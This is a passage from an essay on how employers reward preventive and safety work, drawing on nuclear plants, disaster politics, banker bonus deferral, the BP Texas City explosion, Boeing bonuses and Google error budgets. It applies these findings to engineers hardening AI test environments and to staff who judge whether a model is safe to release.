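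Airlines fit this pattern less well. A crash is immediate and expensive, and the federal aviation regulator inspects airlines, yet their safety declined when their profits did. The simple explanation leaves out whether the owner can afford prevention. The nuclear companies were making large operating profits on plants that were already paid for. A struggling airline might know that maintenance would pay for itself but be unable to borrow the money, or it might be so close to bankruptcy that its lenders would bear much of the loss from a crash. The largest airlines may have had easier access to money, or inspectors may have watched them more closely. Rose's data can't separate these explanations.

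An AI developer could resemble any of these businesses. If a breach of a test environment forced it to take its main product offline, it would lose revenue within hours, as a nuclear plant does when it shuts down. If a model caused harm months later at another company, the developer might bear only part of the loss. How far lessons from machinery apply to software is a separate question.

All these studies measure pressure on companies, and none shows how individual engineers were rated or paid. An engineer who prevents a fire at a nuclear plant doesn't receive the $3 million it would have cost, so the owner's interest reaches her only if managers pass it on through budgets, orders, reviews or bonuses. Nuclear owners apparently did this, since the plants improved, but Hausman's data don't show how. Some companies, including Boeing and BP, have tied bonuses directly to safety, with mixed results.

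### Voters who pay for relief

Elections are closer to performance reviews in that voters judge an official's record at fixed intervals and decide whether she keeps her job. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared the electoral rewards for preventing damage and for repairing it by matching federal disaster spending in American counties with votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

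Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or about one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on votes.

The government's spending followed a similar pattern. Between 1985 and 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. In the three years before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent about one cent, or five cents counting firefighting grants that were mainly a response to terrorism.

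Preparedness seems to have been a good investment. Healy and Malhotra found that spending 1% more on it over two presidential terms reduced disaster damage in the next term by about 0.105%. Total damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, so an extra $6.7 million in spending would save $49.4 million, or about $7.37 per dollar. Later savings bring the total to about $15 per dollar, assuming money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the protection loses 6% of its value each year.

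The $15 figure is very uncertain, since the statistical margin of error alone runs from about $3 to $27. The calculation also applies the 0.105% to damage across the whole country, although about two-thirds of the county records show no preparedness spending in the three years before an election. A 1% increase on zero spending prevents no damage, so the true return may be lower. Healy and Malhotra add that if the government does the most urgent projects first, the next project will be worth less than the average. Even a return of $3 would justify spending more, but it wouldn't show how much more.

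They also tested why voters ignored preparedness. Delay doesn't seem to be the main reason, because voters didn't reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term either. The kind of payment mattered more, since voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not relief that helped a whole community, such as grants for clearing debris. People were rewarding help that they had personally received, rather than simply favouring repair over prevention. An engineer who hardens a shared test environment helps many teams a little, and perhaps none of them will feel that she did them a favour.

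Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't value prevention. In large national surveys, they found that most Americans wanted more spent on it, even if that meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and favoured hypothetical candidates who pursued prevention. Many mentioned it before the researchers brought it up.

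Survey answers have no consequences for respondents, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as others. The researchers suggest that presidents get no credit for preparedness because voters seldom hear about it, while relief follows a disaster that is already in the news.

Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that voters wanted more money for both preparedness and relief, but state legislators were more willing to spend on relief. If legislators expect no credit for prevention, they have little reason to publicise it, so voters can't reward it.

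Engineers and managers could get stuck in the same way. An engineer who assumes that her manager cares only about features may leave the hardening project out of her self-assessment, and then her manager won't know to give her credit for it. Telling the manager would be easy, but it might not be enough. Prevention would still compete with other work in a calibration meeting, much as it competes with other issues in a presidential election, whereas voters can consider it alone in a ballot measure.

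## Deferred pay, clawback and bonuses tied to safety

An employer can also try to encourage prevention by holding back part of people's pay until it knows how their work turned out, or by paying a bonus for safety. Banks have held back pay since the 2008 financial crisis because regulators require it. Factories have long paid safety bonuses, and so have BP and Boeing.

### The rules for bankers

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a banker could collect a large bonus for a loan that went bad two years later. Regulators responded with three tools. Deferral means paying a bonus later, malus means cancelling it before it is paid, and clawback means taking it back after it has been paid.

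The UK acted first, with a 2010 Remuneration Code that made banks defer at least half of bonuses for at least three years, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Limiting Bankers’ Pay Work?*. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) describes later, stricter rules, under which banks had to defer bonuses for three to seven years and be able to claw them back for seven to ten. The rules apply to "material risk takers", people whose work can seriously affect a bank's risks. Barclays had 1,641 of them in 2017.

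In October 2025 the regulators loosened the rules. The most senior bankers now wait four years instead of eight for their full bonus, and receive the first deferred part after one year instead of three, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). On a bonus of £1 million, a bank previously had to defer £600,000. It now has to defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, a total of £468,000. It can pay the other £532,000 at once, then £117,000 a year for four years.

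The regulators chose four years partly because of how long problems take to surface. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) reports that 70% of the bad outcomes of recent risk-taking emerged within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. The regulators also wanted to help UK banks compete for staff with banks in countries that have shorter deferral periods, and hoped to reverse a shift from bonuses to fixed pay, which a bank can't easily cut when it finds that someone made a bad decision.

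The new rules are less protective than the 70% figure suggests, because the bank pays the deferred money gradually. After three years it has paid all but £117,000 of the £1 million, yet more than half of the problems haven't come to light. To recover more than that £117,000, it would have to claw back money the banker may have spent. The regulators point out that a bank can also cancel her unpaid bonuses from other years. A banker who stays and is awarded £1 million every year therefore has plenty to lose, with about £1.17 million in unpaid bonuses just after each award.

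### Whether bankers took less risk

The most direct evidence on the UK code comes from *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021), which compared UK banks with other UK companies and measured how much each added to the risk of a wider financial crisis. After 2010 this contribution rose in both groups, but less at the banks. More of the banks' chief executives also chose to leave.

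Kleymenova and Tuna found only a smaller increase in banks' contribution to systemic risk, but a Bank of England working paper, *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, summarises their result as a decrease. The paper also cites a study by Cerasi and colleagues, which found that bank chief executives' pay became more sensitive to risk after international guidelines came out in 2009. This finding shows that contracts changed, but not that anyone behaved differently.

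After 2010, banks had different pay rules from other companies, but they also faced new rules on how much capital to hold. Yerramilli (2025) warns that such confounding effects make the UK code hard to study. A simulation avoids this problem but depends on its assumptions. *Bonus Caps, Deferrals, and Bankers' Risk-Taking*, by Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan, fitted a model to individual banks and found that deferral made no material difference to risk-taking at any of them. Capping bonuses reduced the volatility of banks' earnings by up to 22% on average.

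Even the effect of caps is disputed. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) argues that there is no empirical evidence that pay restrictions are necessary or sufficient to curb bank risk. That seems too strong if "pay restrictions" includes deferral as well as caps, because Kleymenova and Tuna's comparison is some evidence, though weak.

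Hoffmann and colleagues give a reason why deferral rules could achieve little. Shareholders decide what to reward, and if they were content with risky lending before the rules, they still are afterwards. When a regulator makes them defer bonuses, they can change the size of the bonus or move money into salary. In the model, a moderate delay reliably makes managers more careful only if they have good offers elsewhere. A very long delay always makes them less careful. Shareholders need a bigger bonus to get more care, and bigger bonuses cost more to defer, so they settle for less. Clawing back bonuses adds nothing unless the rule covers salaries too.

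AI engineers have excellent offers elsewhere, so there is a reasonable theoretical case for a moderate delay in their pay. Much still depends on the developer's aims. In the model, bank shareholders accept too much risk because they expect the government to rescue the bank. An AI developer that wants prevention but fails to reward it has no reason to get around its own deferral rule. A developer whose owners prefer faster releases could accept deferral and still promote the engineers who ship the most.

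### When executives' shares vest

Companies outside banking also delay pay, mostly by granting executives shares that vest years later. This gives executives a reason to care about the share price on the day they can sell. It is hard to test whether this affects their decisions, because a company in trouble may change its executives' pay and its plans at the same time.

Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, avoided this problem by looking at when shares vested. Companies had typically set the vesting dates three or four years earlier, so current events are unlikely to explain both the vesting and what the chief executive did that month. The researchers examined companies' purchases of their own shares, which tend to raise the price, and their takeovers of other companies.

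When the amount of a chief executive's shares vesting in a month was one standard deviation higher, the company was 1.2 percentage points more likely to buy back shares that month, compared with an average chance of 24.5%. It was also 0.2 points more likely to announce a takeover, compared with an average of 5.7%. Larger vesting was also associated with share returns about 1.1 percentage points lower over the three years after a buyback. These effects are small, but they suggest that some executives raised the share price at the expense of later value. Chief executives also tended to sell their own shares soon after announcing a buyback.

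One example is Bazaarvoice, a software company that bought a competitor in June 2012. Bazaarvoice's shares rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. The US government sued in January 2013 because the purchase had removed a competitor. Bazaarvoice had to sell the company it had bought, and its shares fell below $7.

Cuts to investment are closer to neglected prevention than buybacks and takeovers are. According to the finance magazine CFO, an earlier paper by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that investment grew more slowly in quarters when more shares vested. The drop equalled 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. However, some of the projects that companies cut may have been wasteful. Edmans and colleagues turned to buybacks and takeovers because it is easier to judge how those turn out.

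These executives had already waited years for their shares, so deferral alone did not make them think long-term. It only changed when they wanted the share price to be high. An AI developer can reduce this incentive by vesting shares in small monthly or quarterly amounts. A single engineer has little power over the share price, but the executives who set her priorities have a great deal.

### Paying for fewer injuries

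The usual safety bonus depends on a safety record rather than the share price. A factory might pay each worker $100 if nobody on her team reports an injury that year. If a worker on a team of 20 cuts her hand in December, reporting it would cost the team $2,000, including her own $100, and her colleagues may let her know they don't want her to report it.

For *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, surveyed health practitioners who treat injured workers. In the survey, 72% said safety incentives motivated people to work safely, but more than three-quarters believed that workers sometimes avoided reporting injuries because of the incentives. More than a third had been asked for treatment that was inadequate but would keep an injury off the record. One described a manager who took a worker from one practitioner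 to another until somebody agreed that the injury needed only first aid. Employers don't have to record injuries of that kind.

Among health practitioners who felt pressure from workers to play down injuries, 61% knew of an incentive programme at a site whose workers they treated, compared with 41% of the others. This is consistent with bonuses suppressing injury reports, but dangerous or large sites may be more likely to have both bonuses and pressure.

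Three years later, GAO's *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012) estimated that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded low injury rates and 14% rewarded safe behaviour, such as pointing out a hazard. GAO found only two studies of how such rewards affected injury reporting, and neither found an effect. Both relied on what workers remembered or believed about reporting, and one covered only nurses in two states. Researchers can't easily count unreported injuries because they seldom have access to medical records. Concern about under-reporting is therefore based mainly on the experience of people who work with these schemes, and nobody has measured its size.

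Customers can add to the pressure by asking a manufacturer for its injury rate before signing a contract. GAO estimated that 38% of the manufacturers that had received such requests rewarded low rates, compared with 13% of other contractors. If business customers ask an AI developer how many security incidents it has had, the developer could face similar pressure and pass it on to its engineers.

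### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Contract workers had just come back from a lunch celebrating their low injury rate, according to Insurance Journal (2012). GAO reports that the refinery tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness.

The injury rate had been improving, but it mostly measured slips, falls and similar accidents. Preventing explosions is called process safety, and it depends on things like working alarms and sound pipes. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, describes how BP's executives took better injury figures as a sign that safety was improving while process safety was getting worse. Three major incidents killed three people at Texas City in 2004, but a report to BP's chief executive on that year described "real advancements"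 in safety without mentioning these incidents.

After a fire and other incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, BP found that its performance contracts had put too much weight on short-term cost cutting. Three of its engineers, including the manager of process safety at Texas City, published the lessons in 2004, the year before the explosion there. They wrote that counts of days away from work are a poor measure of process safety, and recommended separate measures for major hazards.

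The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US secretary of state James Baker, reviewed all five of BP's American refineries and agreed that BP had misread its injury rates. It also blamed frequent changes of refinery manager, and found that three of the five lacked trust and open communication between managers and workers. The panel couldn't determine whether BP had deliberately withheld money for safety. Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, was harsher, saying in EHS Today's *CSB* that executives had challenged refineries in 2004 to cut another 25% from their budgets.

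None of this shows that the injury bonus caused the explosion, since budget cuts and neglected repairs might have led to it anyway. But the bonus gave workers a reason to report fewer injuries, and BP could have learned almost nothing about the risk of an explosion even from honest reports. An AI developer could make the same mistake by paying engineers to reduce service outages and treating a low number of outages as evidence that models can't get out of their test environments.

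### Paying for leading indicators

At a public meeting on Texas City, the CSB urged companies to use leading indicators to spot catastrophic threats before anyone died. BP already had some. A 2001 audit found that a number of hazard recommendations were still open, some from 1993. By 2004 a fifth of the open safety tasks were overdue, and for about ten years the refinery had lacked engineering documents for many of its relief valves. Managers could have based bonuses on these figures without waiting for an accident.

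The American workplace safety regulator, OSHA, similarly recommends rewarding workers for suggesting improvements or attending safety meetings, and dozens of companies in one of its programmes have dropped bonuses for low injury rates, according to SHRM, an association for human resources staff.

People can game these measures too. A team can close an overdue task without fixing the problem, or collect gift cards for trivial suggestions. Still, an inspector can check whether a valve now has its documents far more easily than she can find an injury that nobody reported. How a company handles bad news probably matters more than which bonus it chooses. In three of the four studies GAO found on safety culture and reporting, workers reported more injuries or accidents where the culture was good.

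### Boeing's new formula

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 Max shortly after take-off. Two months later Boeing changed its bonuses so that safety and quality made up 60% of the annual score for its commercial aircraft unit, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing to Tie More Worker Bonuses to Safety After Series of Lapses* (2024). Previously, financial results had made up 75% of the score, and safety and quality had shared the remaining 25% with other operational targets.

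The change was smaller in Boeing's defence and services units, which kept the 25% for operations but devoted all of it to safety and quality. Head-office staff get the average of the three units' scores, so safety and quality make up about 37% of theirs.

The cut in the financial share may do more good than the new measures. Under the old formula, a manager who held up an aircraft to fix a fault risked hurting three-quarters of the score, compared with at most 40% now. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, that reduction alone would encourage more effort on the neglected work. Much also depends on how Boeing measures quality. If it counts the faults inspectors find, it gives inspectors a reason to find fewer.

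In October 2025 the US aviation regulator let Boeing build 42 of its 737 Max aircraft a month, up from the limit of 38 it had set after the accident. This suggests the regulator saw some improvement, but it doesn't show that the bonuses helped, because Boeing had also replaced its chief executive and inspectors were watching its factories closely.

Everyone in the unit shares one score, so a mechanic who spends an extra hour on a door barely changes her own bonus. The formula works more as a statement of priorities than as an individual incentive. An AI developer could reward individual work more directly by including a measure of prevention in each engineer's review, as Microsoft has done for security.

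### Why vesting is not a safety bonus

Anthropic's share units vest over four years, about as long as a British bank must now defer a bonus. But a bank can cancel the unpaid part of the bonus if the banker's decisions turn out badly, while an engineer's shares vest if she stays at the company.

She might still want to harden the test environment, because a catastrophe would reduce the value of her shares. This is a serious argument for paying in shares. If hardening cuts the yearly chance of a breach by two percentage points, as in the earlier example, and a breach would lower the share price by 5%, the work is worth $10,000 a year to an engineer with $10 million in shares and $200 to a recent hire with $200,000. A feature that added 0.1% to the company's value would be worth just as much to each of them, so the shares don't favour the feature over the hardening, but they are a weak reason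 to do either unless the engineer holds a lot of them.

Shares do less to discourage large risks that mainly harm other people. Suppose that releasing a model now, without three more months of safety work, would raise the share price by 5% but add some chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless. An engineer who cares only about the expected value of her shares would favour releasing it now unless the added chance were above about 4.8%. If the company is worth $1 trillion and the disaster would cost everyone else $10 trillion, society should want the company to wait if the added chance is above about 0.45%.

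If she can sell 45% of her shares after the release and before a disaster, she would accept up to an 8.7% chance of disaster. The executives at Bazaarvoice similarly sold their shares after the good news and before the lawsuit.

Most people would mind losing a fortune more than they would enjoy a 5% gain, so the highest risk an engineer would accept is probably lower than these figures. A disaster that threatened her own life would also deter her, whatever she owned. But the example shows why a large shareholding is poor evidence that someone will be careful enough to protect everybody else.

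### Cash for people who judge risk

Pay in shares creates the sharpest conflict of interest for staff who decide whether a model is safe to release. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes paying them in cash instead. If an evaluator holds shares and her warning stops a release, the share price may fall, so she could lose a huge sum by doing her job well. This conflict exists in practice, since OpenAI's advertisement for a Head of Preparedness offered shares as well as a salary.

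One reply was that shares could make a warning more convincing, because an evaluator who calls for a halt that will cost her millions clearly means it. The person who relayed this objection still favoured cash. Another reader answered that a company's response should depend on the size of the risk, not on what the warning cost the person who gave it. That is surely right for a well-run company. A badly run company might give more attention to a warning that cost the evaluator money, but the prospect of that loss might also keep her from speaking up.

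Others worried about expense. One reader estimated that replacing shares with cash for a thousand engineers would cost about $600 million a year. Another pointed out that only a small fraction of them evaluate risks. The proposal is affordable if the group is small. At OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million in share pay per employee, replacing the shares of 50 evaluators would cost $75 million a year, a little over 1% of the company's total spending on share pay.

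Deciding who belongs to that group is harder. A senior manager who can overrule the evaluators has at least as much influence on a release as they do. One reader would have preferred that no technical or policy staff hold shares. A company would also need a rule for people who move between evaluation and other work. An evaluator who switches to cash pay today still owns the shares she has already earned, unless the company makes her sell them.

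Another proposal is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, then give them a huge prize. Only people with other income could afford to take such a job. If the company fixed a problem because of an evaluator's warning, that evaluator would never win the prize.

Another idea was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. This would give staff a stake in that outcome, but someone would have to judge when the world had reached it, perhaps decades later.

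The best objection to paying evaluators only in cash is that it removes their stake in the company's future. One compromise, drawn from bank pay, is to make part of their pay work like a loan to the company. Hoffmann and colleagues mention a proposal by Edmans and Liu to do this for executives, for example with an uninsured pension. An AI developer could defer part of its evaluators' salaries for four years. They would lose that money if a disaster bankrupted the company, but it would not grow when a release pushed up the share price. No AI developer is known to have tried this.

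### Deciding on a clawback

A company could make vesting depend on safety by reserving the right to cancel unvested shares after a serious failure. Somebody would then have to decide whom to blame. An engineer's manager knows the work best, but she may have told the engineer to skip the hardening and finish the calendar feature. Senior executives have a similar conflict if they set the deadline. A committee of outside directors would be more independent but would depend on the company's staff to explain what happened.

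Whoever decides will know how things turned out, and Baron and Hershey's experiments suggest that knowing about a bad outcome will make a reasonable decision look careless. If engineers think a committee will punish bad luck, their safest course is to avoid working on the test environment at all.

Bank regulators expect banks to freeze a person's unpaid bonuses until an investigation ends, so that the person can't collect the money while the facts are unclear. At an AI developer, the threat of a freeze could also discourage an engineer from speaking up, especially if she suspects that managers would use it against their critics.

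Staff may also hide incidents. Suppose an engineer with $300,000 in unvested shares finds that an old mistake of hers let a model reach an outside machine. If she reports it, there is a 50% chance that the company will cancel her shares, an expected loss of $150,000. If she keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that someone will find out and the company will cancel them, an expected loss of $60,000. Hiding the breach therefore reduces her expected loss by $90,000, even though the rule was meant to make her careful.

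The company could change this by promising never to cancel the engineer's shares over a mistake she reports herself, and always to cancel them if she hides one. Reporting would then cost her nothing, while keeping quiet would still carry an expected loss of $60,000. The company would give up some of its power to punish carelessness, but it would learn about more breaches while it could still repair the damage. It could still cancel shares when someone knowingly skips a required safety review, since that is a deliberate choice that the company can check for without waiting for a disaster.

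## How software teams differ from physical operations

Most of the evidence on maintenance and safety bonuses comes from work on pumps, reactors, aircraft and refineries. Engineers at an AI developer work mainly on software, which fails in different ways and leaves different records. Some of these differences make preventive work easier to reward, and others make it harder.

### Decay and technical debt

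A pump wears out with use, so its owner can estimate from past failures when to replace it, as in the age-replacement model. A program runs the same way from one day to the next unless something around it changes, which usually happens. Other teams update the code it depends on, attackers find new methods, and a test environment that contained last year's model may not contain a more capable one.

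An engineer has no maintenance table showing when her preventive work is due, so the work is harder to justify at a performance review. But she does know when most of the changes happened. Her manager could ask her to retest the environment whenever the company trains a new model, and give her credit for it.

Technical debt is programmers' term for the future work that quick solutions create. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google described how it builds up in systems that use machine learning. They argued that the learning code is only a small part of such a system and that changing any one input can alter how the whole system behaves. They also urged teams to reward people for deleting features and improving stability as much as for making a model more accurate.

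AI tools now write much of the code, and the evidence on how much technical debt this creates is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. One large study found that AI-written code introduces technical debt. Another found that the coding tool Cursor sped up open-source projects in the short term but made their code more complex in the long term. However, a controlled experiment found that code written with AI help was no harder for other programmers to maintain.

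Researchers can measure part of a project's technical debt by counting comments in which programmers admit that their code needs more work. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) uses these comments to compare software built on language models with other software. Paying engineers to reduce the number of comments would be a mistake, because deleting a comment is much easier than fixing the code.

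### One defect, many copies

A faulty software release can reach every customer at once, whereas when a pump fails at a refinery, the others usually keep running. In March 2026 Amazon blamed a bad code deployment for an outage of nearly six hours on its shopping site, according to Futurism. An internal note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single failure affected many people or systems.

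A software fix reaches every copy, so an hour of prevention can be worth far more in software than in a factory. But copying also makes that value harder to measure. A refinery with 1,000 separate pumps has 1,000 records to learn from, while a company that sets up 1,000 test environments from the same file has something closer to one, because a mistake in the file weakens all of them. Even a company with enough environments to compare breach rates of 4% and 2% might therefore learn little from the comparison.

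### Mistakes that engineers can and can't undo

Engineers can often undo a bad release within minutes by going back to the previous version, which weakens the case for preventing ordinary faults. If a calendar feature shows the wrong time zone for ten minutes, preventing the mistake might not have been worth a week of extra testing.

A company can't undo the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by restoring an earlier version, because the thief keeps a copy. It also can't always undo what an AI agent has done, such as sending a customer's money to a stranger. Engineers who are used to quick repairs may treat these risks like any other bug. Before deciding how much prevention a project needs, a manager can ask whether restoring the earlier version would repair the harm.

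Amazon has a rule of this kind for its S3 storage service, where a bad change could permanently destroy customers' data. Engineers proposing a change that might affect whether data survives stop to review it, list the threats and plan safeguards. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, described the rule in a talk covered by the Japanese site ASCII (大谷 (2026), in *ありがとうヴァーナー 「自らの仕事に誇りを持て」は働くすべての人に向けたエール*). The rule works as a release gate because the change can't go ahead without the review.

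### Records, near misses and changing teams

Software teams use version control, which stores each change with its author and date. Two years after an engineer closes a network route, her company can check who closed it and whether anyone has reopened it. The company could then pay her a deferred bonus for work that lasted, even if her old manager has left. But the record can't show whether closing the route prevented a breach.

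Near misses are easier to record in software than in physical operations, because software teams don't have to rely on people to report them. In a test environment, an alarm can log every attempt by a model to use a closed route. An engineer who controls the alarm could still change what it logs, so somebody else should check the settings.

Automatic records can be large enough to reveal small differences in reliability. Suppose one service fails 0.1% of users' requests and another fails 0.2%. If failures were independent, about 23,500 requests to each service would be enough to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. A service that handles a million requests every four weeks receives that many in less than a day. In practice, a single bad release can cause thousands of failures together, so a fair comparison would take longer.

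Changes in staff make the records harder to use, because a company could keep a complete history of the test environment but lose everyone who remembers why a particular route was dangerous. The software company that He and colleagues studied had 802 developers in its records over 28 months, but only 246 (31%) were active throughout. Some of the others joined partway through or left, and some may have written code only occasionally.

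### Inspectors and new models

Software companies have few equivalents of the government inspectors at nuclear plants, so most of the pressure to keep up preventive work has to come from inside the company. A company can give some of its own staff the power to stop a launch, and OpenAI has introduced release gates. But staff who might delay a launch depend on the company for their pay and promotions.

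AI developers also replace their models quickly. Between September 2025 and February 2026, during the period that He and colleagues studied, Anthropic released three new models that programmers could use for coding. An engineer could improve the safeguards around one model, and customers could move to another before her annual review.

A new model has no failure history of its own, and tests can only partly make up for that. Suppose it completes 1,000 test tasks without escaping its environment. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true escape rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 escapes in a million tasks. This estimate also assumes that the test tasks resemble the tasks customers will give the model.

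### Google's error budget

At Google, site reliability engineers keep services running while product developers build features. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in Google's book on reliability, describes a conflict between the two groups. Managers judge developers largely on how fast they ship, which encourages quick releases. Reliability engineers have a reason to resist them because managers judge these engineers on how well the service runs. How much testing a release gets can then depend on who negotiates better.

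To settle this in advance, the two groups agree on an error budget, the amount of failure they will tolerate. If a service's target is to work 99.9% of the time, the budget is the remaining 0.1%, or 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day period. At 99.99% it would be 4.32 minutes, and at 99.999% about 26 seconds.

A large service is rarely down for everyone at once, so Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime. If a service receives a million requests in four weeks and has a 99.9% success target, its error budget is 1,000 failed requests.

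Google doesn't aim for 100% availability because users wouldn't notice the difference when their own phones and networks fail more often than the service does. In one of its examples, a service earns $1 million, and raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in another $900, so the improvement isn't worth making if it costs more than that.

The team may release new features as long as some of the budget remains. Once the team has used it up, releases stop. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, sets out how this could work for a game service at Google:

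- If errors over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults.
- If its own bug or mistake caused the problem, the team must work on reliability. If a company-wide network fault caused it, the team can keep building features.
- If one incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, which is about eight minutes of downtime at 99.9%, the team must investigate and give at least one fix top priority.
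- If people disagree about the calculation or what to do, the chief technology officer decides.

The exception for security fixes could let the engineer with the test environment close dangerous network routes during a freeze, while the calendar feature was on hold.

The error budget turns a future loss into a limit on what engineers can ship now. Suppose a service has a 99.9% target, which allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in any 30 days, and it was down for 30 minutes on day 1. On day 11 an engineer is ready to release a feature. If she skips half a day of tests, the release has a 5% chance of causing a 20-minute outage. That would bring the total to 50 minutes and stop releases for about 20 days, until the first outage is more than 30 days old. Skipping the tests would therefore lose an average of one day of shipping time. If testing cuts the chance of an outage to 1%, the average loss falls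 to 0.2 days. Half a day of testing saves 0.8 days on average, so it is worth doing even if she cares only about shipping. Her colleagues also have a reason to want the tests done, because the freeze would stop their releases too.

With most of the error budget left, the same outage wouldn't stop releases, and she would have less reason to test. Google intends this because it wants developers to take more risks when a service is doing well and fewer when it isn't.

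The budget period also matters. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* describes a budget that can reset each month. A team that exceeds its budget on day 28 would wait only a couple of days for a new one, and a team with 40 minutes left on the last day could take a big risk just before the reset. Measuring over the past 30 days instead removes both problems.

Error budgets also reward cautious releases. According to O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, teams can save some of the budget by releasing a change gradually or trying it on 1% of users. A fault that affects only 1% of requests would take 72 hours to use up a budget of 43.2 minutes, and the engineers should have noticed it by then.

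Google's introduction to reliability engineering describes developers who dodge launch reviews by calling their launches "flag flips" or "incremental updates". Error budgets partly avoid this problem, because the company counts failed requests whatever developers call the change that caused them.

The error budget still depends on people with the authority to stop launches. Google also lets teams loosen a reliability target when it slows their launches too much. This is sensible if the target was stricter than users needed, but managers could do it just to meet a deadline. Because everyone on the team shares the budget, a manager can't use it to decide which engineer deserves a raise.

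Stopping releases can reduce one of the main causes of outages. Thurgood reports that changes cause roughly 70% of outages, and Google Cloud (2018) also names new releases as a leading cause, although it treats a freeze as a last resort. Both sources are Google's descriptions of its own method, and neither compares teams with and without an error budget, so they are better evidence of how the incentive should work than of how much prevention it produces.

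### Why error budgets don't work for catastrophes

An error budget sets an acceptable rate of failure, and teams can release only while some of the budget remains. Some slow web pages are acceptable, but no sensible company would plan for a certain number of thefts of its model weights each year. A budget of zero would allow no releases at all. A company could choose a tiny figure instead, such as one theft every thousand years, but it couldn't tell from its own records whether it was meeting the target.

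O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* makes a similar exception, describing 100% as the wrong reliability target for nearly everything except products such as pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Google also distinguishes between an address book that sometimes fails to load profile pictures and one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. For the second fault, it recommends taking the whole service down during repairs, however much of the error budget is left.

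When failures are rare, the budget can even encourage risk. At the earlier breach rates of 4% and 2% a year, the chance of 30 days without a breach is about 99.7% before hardening and 99.8% after it. The team would almost always have its full budget either way, and under Google's rule a full budget lets it take more risks. A freeze after a breach might prevent the next one but couldn't recover stolen weights.

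A company could instead set a budget for something frequent and harmless. Suppose it stages 200 attacks a month on its test environments and stops releases if more than two succeed. It can tolerate a few successful attacks because its own staff carry them out. An engineer who neglects hardening would then risk delaying the calendar feature within weeks. To keep this leading indicator useful, the company would have to make the attacks harder as real attackers and models improved.

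### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured progress by counting the pull requests (proposed code changes) that engineers merged each month. The chief technology officer and colleagues analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests.

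The company reached its target after ten months. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output by about 46%. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of the target.

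| Measure | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

Engineers don't seem to have split their work into tiny pull requests or abandoned maintenance, as the multitasking problem might lead them to do. Pull requests got larger, and the number for maintenance, such as tests and clean-up, grew as fast as the total. The number that fixed bugs grew faster, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code.

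The target didn't measure code review, which is a kind of prevention, and people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it had 310 at the end. Reviewers commented on about 65 of those 310, up from 39 of the original 100, so people did more careful reviewing in total. But the number with no human comment rose from 61 to about 245, and the number that no person reviewed at all rose from 11 to about 99.

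To judge quality, He and colleagues looked at how often engineers reversed a change after merging it, and whether AI-written changes soon needed fixes. Neither measure got worse as a share of all pull requests, but reversals per developer rose by about 40% because each developer produced many more changes. The number matters more than the share for faults that could cause a catastrophe.

The researchers had no direct measure of defects, outages or how hard the code would be to maintain. Their measures would also miss an open network route that nobody had exploited yet. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but they can't rule out slower damage. The company had generous budgets for AI tools and a lot of new code, so other companies may see smaller gains.

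### Much more code, slightly more releases

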